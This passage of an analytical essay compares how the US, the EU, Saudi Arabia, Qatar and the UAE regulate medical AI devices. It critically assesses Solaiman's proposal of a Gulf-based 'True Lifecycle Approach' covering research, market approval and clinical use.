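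Saudi manufacturers must notify the SFDA within 10 days of a significant change and within 30 days of a lesser one. The manufacturer decides whether a change is significant. Solaiman thought in 2024 that makers of adaptive AI needed more guidance on this decision.

In *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) credit the United States with agility and the EU with accountability. They argue that the American system lets manufacturers update software quickly and check it against data from real patients, but that software can deteriorate unnoticed after sale. The EU demands more documentation and assigns responsibility more clearly beforehand, but risks leaving outdated models in hospitals. They also point out that monitoring takes staff and equipment that many hospitals lack. Their paper is an opinion article without new data, and the low uptake of change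 control plans suggests that manufacturers still make little use of the flexibility the American system offers.

### Monitoring in use

Regulators who allow faster changes depend more on finding out when a device fails. Solaiman doubts that the FDA can do this. He relies on *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), by Babic, Cohen and colleagues. Cohen also edited the *Research Handbook* with him. The researchers linked 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared through 510(k) to 943 reports in the FDA's adverse event database from 2010 to 2023. They found that 90.88 per cent of these reports were labelled "malfunction", compared with 77.05 per cent of reports on devices without AI.

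The database labels reports as death, injury or malfunction, so the figure does not mean that 90 per cent of AI devices malfunction, or that they fail more often than other devices. A manufacturer must report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, so the label covers both trivial and very dangerous outcomes. For instance, most of the reports about one laboratory system concerned misidentified microbes, and the researchers could not tell how much harm this had done. Both deaths in the sample involved users of a blood glucose monitor, and neither report attributed the death to the device.

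The reports also come from very few products. The laboratory system and the glucose monitor together account for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent, but in their own breakdown the four most-reported product types make up only about 82 per cent. Either way, the 90 per cent figure largely describes a few products.

The study's stronger finding is that none of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73 per cent did not show whether a health professional had made the report. A regulator that does not know where errors happen cannot detect an algorithm that works well in one hospital and badly in another. The study therefore supports Solaiman's criticism of American monitoring, but it does not show that Europe or Saudi Arabia does better, and he offers no comparable figures for either.

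### Hard law and soft law

Solaiman writes that the most significant difference between the AI Act and the FDA's guidelines is that the Act is binding "hard law". This is true of the two documents, but the comparison sets a European statute against American guidance and leaves out the American statute. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress extended in 1976 to create modern device regulation, makes FDA authorisation a legal requirement for most diagnostic AI. Federal regulations also require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. The FDA's advice on how AI developers can meet these duties is not binding. A company may take another approach, but it still has to convince the FDA.

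The EU works in much the same way, with guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group alongside the binding device regulations. Solaiman's contrast does hold in a narrower form, because the EU has enacted duties specifically for AI, such as those on training data and human oversight, and the United States has no equivalent for medical devices. The EU's duties do not yet apply to devices, so a hospital buying software in December 2026 gets little benefit from them.

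Lee and colleagues attribute the contrast to legal tradition, since American common law develops case by case while European civil law sets duties in advance. This explains some of the difference in liability, where American courts decide individual claims and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets courts presume a defect in some cases. It explains less about market approval, which is governed by statute in both the United States and the EU.

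### What the Saudi guidance requires

The SFDA issued its AI guidance, MDS-G010, in late 2022. The full title is *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) technologies based Medical Devices* (2022). It applies to AI that diagnoses, manages or predicts disease by analysing medical data, and it expects manufacturers to produce three kinds of clinical evidence:

- **Valid clinical association.** The device's output must relate to the condition. For mammography software, the manufacturer would show from published research or new studies that the features it marks are signs of breast cancer.
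- **Analytical validation.** The software must process its input correctly. The manufacturer would test it on a large set of labelled mammograms from several medical centres.
- **Clinical validation.** The output must be useful in the care of the intended patients. The manufacturer would measure, among other things, how many cancers the software finds and how many healthy women it wrongly flags.

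Other recommendations are more specific to AI. Manufacturers should test the device's performance in different groups of patients and compare doctors who use it with doctors who don't. If another country has already approved the device, they should validate it locally. After sale, they must continuously monitor its safety, effectiveness and performance.

Much of the SFDA's guidance comes from elsewhere, and Solaiman's 2024 study calls it a patchwork of international best practices. The three kinds of evidence come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which device authorities coordinate their rules. The SFDA adapted its more detailed advice on clinical evaluation from the World Health Organization (WHO) and lists an FDA proposal on changes to AI software and a South Korean guideline as further reading.

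The WHO material cannot be *Regulatory Considerations on Artificial Intelligence for Health*, because that document came out in 2023. It covers documentation, risk management, validation, data quality, privacy and collaboration across a product's life. Solaiman considers it comprehensive but mainly technical, with no means of redress for patients.

The Saudi system resembles the EU's in structure. A manufacturer must first satisfy general device law and then deal with additional expectations for AI. Under the basic requirements, which the SFDA (2021) set out in MDS-REQ 1, a device needs registration and marketing authorisation to enter the Saudi market. But the EU sets out its additional expectations for AI in a statute that covers many industries, whereas Saudi Arabia does so in guidance for medical devices alone.

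### Does the SFDA go further than the EU?

In the same comparison, Solaiman writes that the Saudi approach "clearly goes further than the EU" because the AI Act does not address health matters directly relevant to AI devices. But in his earlier 2024 study, he judged MDS-G010 probably non-binding because it stipulates no sanctions, even though the abstract says that the SFDA "pioneered binding requirements". Only the parts that restate underlying device law bind manufacturers. He also declined to assess the requirements because there was too little information about their effect in practice.

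Later documents support that judgement. The SFDA's *Guidance on Digital Health Products* (2025) refers to "additional regulatory requirements" for AI, but the applicable rules it sets out say that manufacturers "shall comply" with MDS-REQ 1 and list MDS-G010 among the guidance. In August 2026 the SFDA's website still dated MDS-G010, now titled *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices*, to January 2023. In a March 2026 presentation, *Regulatory Updates*, an SFDA director, Alghuraibi (2026), mentioned planned guidance on cybersecurity and other subjects but no revision of MDS-G010. Alghuraibi reported that the SFDA had authorised 129,752 products in 2025, but not how many used AI. There is still no public record from which to judge whether the guidance makes devices safer.

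The comparison also omits the MDR, which is half of the European system. The AI Act contains little on clinical evidence because the MDR already requires a clinical evaluation. In 2020 the Medical Device Coordination Group recommended essentially the same three kinds of evidence for medical software that MDS-G010 later adopted for AI. Monitoring after sale is not distinctively Saudi either, since the MDR imposes surveillance duties by statute. Solaiman credits the SFDA with making the FDA's life cycle approach binding, but the sentence he relies on appears in a list of good practices adapted from the WHO.

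His claim that the SFDA sometimes acted before the FDA is better supported. The SFDA cited American guidance on managing the risks of medical AI in 2022, before the FDA recognised the same document in early 2023. It also applied ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, to AI devices before the FDA adopted it. The FDA has since caught up, and ISO 13485 has been part of its binding quality rules since February 2026. International guidance is catching up too. The IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) covers AI devices through to their withdrawal from use.

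The SFDA's 2025 guidance contains a better example of the regulator going further, which Solaiman does not use. It addresses wellness products that doctors recommend or prescribe for medical purposes. A manufacturer that knows of such use must report it promptly, and the SFDA will assess whether the product is really a medical device. This covers the case that most concerned Solaiman and Malik in Europe, where classification depends mainly on the purpose the manufacturer declares. It still leaves out products whose makers do not know, or can plausibly deny knowing, how doctors use them.

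### Bias and patients' rights

All three regimes treat bias as a safety problem. The FDA recommends training and test data that represent the device's intended patients, but its public summaries often do not show whether the manufacturer followed this advice. Almarie and colleagues found data on race or ethnicity for only 26 of the 168 devices from 2024. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a bias assessment for 60 of 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but doctors and patients cannot check. The AI Act will at least legally require an examination for bias, so the EU goes further here than the SFDA, whose advice on subgroups is only a recommendation.

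Solaiman calls the Saudi approach patient-centric because MDS-G010 recognises that AI can undermine trust in healthcare and tells manufacturers to measure outcomes that matter to patients. Those are good standards for evidence, but MDS-G010 gives patients no right to refuse AI, receive an explanation or obtain redress. Solaiman criticises the EU and the FDA for such omissions. Patients also play almost no part in Saudi monitoring. Alghuraibi reports that the SFDA received 183,644 adverse event reports and complaints about medical devices in 2025, of which 286 came from the public.

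## Does he see the EU or the Gulf as the model for other countries?

Solaiman recommends the Gulf, although he thinks no single Gulf state has a complete system. He combines Qatar's rules for research, Saudi Arabia's for market approval and the United Arab Emirates' for clinical use into the True Lifecycle Approach (TLA), which he offers to regulators elsewhere. He considers the AI Act an important development but poorly suited to healthcare.

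### From AI to law

Solaiman (2023), in *From 'AI to Law' in Healthcare*, divided the path from a new technology to a new law into four stages. First, hospitals start using AI, which brings unfamiliar legal problems such as autonomous decisions, unexplained output and biased data. Second, legal scholars test whether existing law, mainly the law of negligence, can deal with these problems, and find that it can up to a point. Third, governments and bodies such as the World Health Organization issue guidelines as a stopgap, and these feed into consultations on legislation. Fourth, legislators pass new laws. His example was the AI Act, which was still a draft at the time.

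American product law is an example of how existing rules become harder to apply in the second stage. A manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor who prescribes the device, because the doctor is expected to understand it. Solaiman cites the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who asks whether this rule can still hold when doctors cannot understand the technology they use.

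In 2023 Solaiman thought the whole process was slow but necessary, but he has since become less confident about where it leads. The Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's *Medical AI Conference Report*, from a meeting in Hong Kong in November 2024, includes his view that the AI Act "arguably fails to build trust in healthcare". He also expected a mixture of hard and soft law to remain the norm for the foreseeable future.

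Solaiman's four stages create a difficulty for his choice of the Gulf as a model. The Qatari guidelines and most of the Saudi guidance are soft law, which belongs to the third stage, while the AI Act has reached the fourth. By legal force, the EU would be ahead, even with the Act's duties for medical devices delayed. His preference for the Gulf therefore has to rest on what the rules contain.

### Shared principles of medical law

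Countries disagree about how far to regulate AI in general. Solaiman describes an American preference for free markets, a "behemoth-like" European statute and a Chinese system based on state control, and he thinks none of them is right for every country. He finds much more agreement in medicine. Doctors almost everywhere must obtain informed consent, avoid harming patients and keep their information confidential. He points to an English judgment and a Chinese statute that both protect confidentiality, and to the international covenant that recognises a right to the highest attainable standard of health. He argues that rules based on these principles could work in many countries, whereas the AI Act sorts risks across all industries and largely does not address the principles of medical law.

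These principles are widely shared, but they leave too many questions open to fully support his argument. Solaiman himself notes that in China and the Middle East, the patient's family often takes part in consent or even makes the decision. If a law lets patients refuse AI, a legislator must still decide whether a daughter can refuse on her father's behalf.

He has a better argument about scope. At the Hong Kong conference, the legal scholar Sara Gerke said that hospitals should think of themselves as "hiring" an AI tool instead of buying one. A test of a doctor's abilities does not show how she will perform in an existing team. The same is true of software whose results depend on who enters the data and who acts on the output. A check before sale cannot show how the tool will perform in a particular hospital, so someone has to keep evaluating it there. The TLA is meant to connect that evaluation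 with the earlier work done in the laboratory and by the regulator. It also covers AI for hospital administration, which device law mostly leaves out.

### Research in Qatar

Solaiman finds few rules anywhere for the research phase. His example of guidance for that phase is Qatar's *Research Guidelines for Healthcare AI Development*, published in April 2025 after a three-year project at HBKU. He led the project, whose team included specialists in law, biomedicine, engineering and Islamic bioethics. Qatar's Ministry of Public Health was the official adviser.

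The guidelines are a voluntary checklist of about fifty pages for researchers, covering development, external validation (testing a system on data from outside the original project) and deployment. Researchers who use it record whom the system is for, what accuracy they consider good enough, whether they comply with Qatar's data protection law of 2016, and which groups are missing from their data, for instance by ethnicity, citizenship or language. Much of this reflects local concerns. Fairness in the guidelines mainly means correcting the shortage of Middle Eastern data, and the section on accountability draws on Islamic bioethics to place responsibility on people rather than machines.

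The project also designed a certification process in which researchers would submit the completed checklist to an expert committee, which would review the system and certify it. The team built a working mock website for this, but whether certification is the best method remains undecided. One alternative was to have the ethics boards that approve research on people ask for the checklist. The team decided that the guidelines should complement those boards' work but did not settle how.

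Solaiman suggests several ways to encourage developers to get a voluntary certificate. The ministry could require it for government funding or for access to national health data. The certificate could also serve as a defence if the system later harms someone, perhaps alongside a scheme that compensates patients without proof of fault. Access to data looks like the better incentive, since developers need data and patients would give up nothing. A liability defence without a compensation scheme would leave an injured patient worse off because the developer had completed the certification paperwork, which seems to conflict with a model that puts patients first.

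### Approval in Saudi Arabia and clinical use in the Emirates

For market approval, the TLA adopts the Saudi guidance on AI devices, MDS-G010. Solaiman thinks its mixture of binding device law and advice might suit poorer countries, which could pick the best rules from several regulators without first building a system like the FDA's. He concedes that the mixture makes it harder to tell whether a manufacturer has broken the law or only departed from good practice. In his July 2025 article for Diplomatic Courier, *A True Lifecycle Approach for Governing Healthcare AI*, he goes further than the Saudi rules and argues that regulators need powers over healthcare AI that currently requires no approval.

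The third phase is based on two policies that are binding despite their name. The Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Healthcare Sector* (2018) applies to hospitals, insurers, drug manufacturers, researchers and anyone else who uses Abu Dhabi patient data for AI. Hospitals must audit their AI regularly, make clear the boundary between the doctor's role and the software's, and report all known or suspected incidents to the department. The department may inspect hospitals and impose sanctions.

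The Dubai Health Authority's 2021 policy is more detailed. As Solaiman describes it, hospitals and developers must disclose which data sets they used and what part the health professional plays in the final decision. Users must be able to appeal against significant decisions, and the authority can punish breaches. Mukherjee and Alase (2026), in *How is AI in healthcare being regulated in the UAE?*, add that users have a right to a clear explanation of what the AI does and which data it uses. Solaiman says Abu Dhabi has similar provisions, but its 2018 policy contains no right of appeal.

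Dubai also requires designers, developers, operators and end users to agree on who is accountable for the AI's output. According to BMJ Future Health, Solaiman thinks modern medicine has not settled who is responsible when a doctor's AI tool misses something and a patient is harmed. Today it is usually the doctor and the hospital, but he thinks that will not hold if employers require doctors to use AI. Dubai's rule makes the parties settle the matter in advance but does not specify how, so a hospital with little bargaining power could end up accepting most of the responsibility.

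Solaiman's account of the Emirates relies on these two policies, but Abu Dhabi has since added to them. The Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Standard* (2025), in force since October 2025, covers AI systems, including those for billing and administration, from conception to withdrawal. Hospitals must tell patients in plain language when AI contributes to a decision, and inform them of their right to opt out "where applicable". These requirements come closer to Solaiman's Bill of Rights than anything in the older policies.

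### One system through all three phases

Suppose a team in Doha develops software that reads mammograms. Under the Qatari guidelines, the team would notice early that its training images include few South Asian women, although many live in Qatar. It could then collect more images before finalising the design. Solaiman argues that a record of this work would help the manufacturer show the Saudi regulator that the software works for its intended patients. If the software then missed a tumour in a Dubai hospital, the same record would help the hospital report the error and find its cause.

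Solaiman writes that the EU offers little at the research stage, and the AI Act does exempt research and testing before a product goes on the market. But a provider that wants to sell a high-risk system in the EU will have to document its design choices, the origin of its data and any gaps in them, and the data must suit the place where people will use the system. The provider cannot do this well without records from the research phase. The Qatari checklist's main addition is that it applies to researchers before there is a product, and it also covers projects that never become high-risk products. But it is voluntary, so a hospital in Dubai can count on seeing the records only if its contract with the developer requires it.

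The Saudi phase would add little for a manufacturer that already complies with EU law, since the MDR requires much the same clinical evidence. The Emirati phase adds the most. Under the AI Act, no one has to tell the mammography patient that software read her scan, but in Abu Dhabi the hospital would have to. In Dubai she could ask for an explanation and challenge the result, if "users" includes patients, as Solaiman assumes. Incident reports would go to the hospital's regulator, which can act against the hospital as well as the product.

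The three phases do not fit together as neatly as this example suggests. Abu Dhabi's 2025 standard requires an AI system's servers to be in the Emirates and allows its developers and support staff to connect remotely only from within the country, so the team in Doha could not maintain its own software from there. Solaiman, Bashir and Dieng, in *Regulating AI in health in the Middle East* (2024), found that Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates take different approaches to sending data abroad. The TLA does not remove these differences, so a developer who wants to use all three systems has to deal with them.

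### Objections and replies

The example also shows the main weakness of the TLA as a model, which is that no country has tried it. Solaiman assembled it from separate rules that different authorities wrote for different purposes. His claim that each phase reinforces the next is a reasonable prediction. Abu Dhabi now comes closest to trying the model, because its 2025 standard covers development as well as use and federal law requires medical software to be registered. However, the standard binds licensed healthcare bodies, so it affects outside developers mainly through the hospitals that buy their systems.

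Solaiman calls the Qatar guidelines "a strong proof of concept", and he discloses that he led the project that produced them. The guidelines do show that lawyers, doctors and engineers can agree on a detailed checklist. But he does not say how many research teams have used it or whether any changed a design as a result, and an outside evaluation would be more convincing than his own.

He raises several other objections himself:

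- **Centralisation.** The Gulf examples work partly because these states have compact health systems and strong central government. The United States and the EU have more regulators and more competing interests.
- **Expertise.** Few people know enough about AI, ethics, law and medicine to sit on a review committee. Even wealthy Gulf states struggle to find them, and in poorer countries a new layer of review could worsen inequality.
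- **Cost.** The AI Act already places heavy demands on companies in the EU, and the TLA could add to them. It might duplicate paperwork without making patients safer.

He replies to all three objections that the TLA can be applied proportionately. Countries can build it into reviews and audits they already have, and skip whatever their law already covers. This answers the objection about cost reasonably well. If the EU left out everything that the MDR and the AI Act already require, it would only need to add earlier checks on research, notice to patients and a way to challenge decisions. The reply is weaker on expertise, because an existing ethics board that receives a fifty-page AI checklist still needs a member who can judge the answers.

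Proportionality also weakens Solaiman's larger claim, because the more each country trims the TLA to fit its own institutions, the less it is a single model. It would still be a useful way to look for gaps, which may be all he needs, since he says that the TLA "may ultimately be rejected" and that he wants to stir debate. He was bolder in an article for Diplomatic Courier, where he called the Gulf states "uniquely positioned" to pioneer a global model. He listed two of their advantages as centralised government and large, varied foreign populations, which give them a reason to test AI on different groups.

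### Have the Gulf rules worked?

Solaiman reports no sanctions, audit results or changes in patients' health under the Abu Dhabi and Dubai policies. Mukherjee and Alase, whose law firm advises on these rules, warn companies of enforcement action and exclusion from the market but cite no case of either. Abu Dhabi's 2018 policy promised a framework for evaluating how well AI works in the emirate's health sector, but Solaiman, Mukherjee and Alase mention no results from it. The Emirati rules are formally binding, but these accounts do not show how strictly the authorities apply them. There cannot be better evidence from the EU yet because its rules for devices are still pending.

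Some of the Emirati requirements would be very hard to enforce as written. Dubai requires AI to be free of bias. Abu Dhabi's 2025 standard requires datasets to have no missing values, but almost no collection of hospital records is that complete. The AI Act is more realistic, since it requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". If a regulator cannot apply a rule literally, it has to decide case by case what to overlook, and companies cannot tell in advance what it will accept.

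### The case for the EU as a model

*The strategic trajectory of artificial intelligence in Qatar's healthcare sector*, a 2026 article, praises Qatar's data protection law as a mature balance between privacy and research, but reportedly recommends the EU's pairing of the AI Act with product liability as an example to follow. There is a good argument for that pairing, because the AI Act has no compensation rules of its own and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive supplies them.

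EU rules may also spread without anyone recommending them. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and in some cases to those whose systems produce output that people use there. A Saudi manufacturer that wants European customers must comply, and may find it cheaper to sell the same version at home. Lawyers call this the "Brussels effect". For medical AI it will be weak until the device rules apply in 2028, but European device law already has some influence. Mukherjee and Alase write that the Emirates' federal registration guidelines for medical software align closely with EU device rules and American standards. Abu Dhabi's 2018 policy requires AI software to have a certificate from a "recognized international" agency. In practice that may well mean European or American approval. If so, part of Solaiman's Gulf model depends on the systems he wants to improve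 on.

Trade spreads rules about products far more easily than rules about hospitals. A manufacturer can submit the same technical file in different countries, but it cannot make a hospital tell patients that software read their scans. Even if the AI Act becomes the world's standard for medical software, other countries will have to write their own rules for clinical use, and they can learn more about those rules from the Emirates than from the EU.

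So far neither model has prevailed. Chambers and Partners' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, finds that countries are diverging in how they regulate medical AI. Abu Dhabi is promoting its own ideas abroad. In April 2025 it gathered officials from several countries to work on a declaration of principles for healthcare AI. The Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *DoH unites efforts with senior IGO to shape declaration on AI governance* (2025) describes the declaration as a future reference for governments.

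At home, though, Abu Dhabi seems to have moved closer to the EU. Its 2018 policy came three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act and has no risk tiers. The 2025 standard has them, and they look familiar:

| Remaining risk in Abu Dhabi | What follows | Nearest tier of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | The system may not be deployed | Banned practices |
| High | Conformity assessment before and after deployment | High-risk systems |
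| Medium | Safeguards and risk reports | Systems with transparency duties |
| Low or very low | No formal risk reports, but continued monitoring | All other systems |

The standard never mentions the AI Act, and its listed references all come from Abu Dhabi. But it uses the term "conformity assessments" and refers to "limited" and "minimal" risk, as European officials do when they explain the Act, so some borrowing is likely.

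The EU and Abu Dhabi assign risk tiers differently. In the EU, mammography software is high-risk because of its device class, whatever precautions the hospital takes. Abu Dhabi bases the tier on the risk that remains after precautions, which the healthcare body's own staff assess, subject to audits by the department. A hospital that rates the remaining risk as medium avoids the conformity assessment. This gives hospitals much the same discretion that Solaiman and Malik criticised the AI Act for giving providers.
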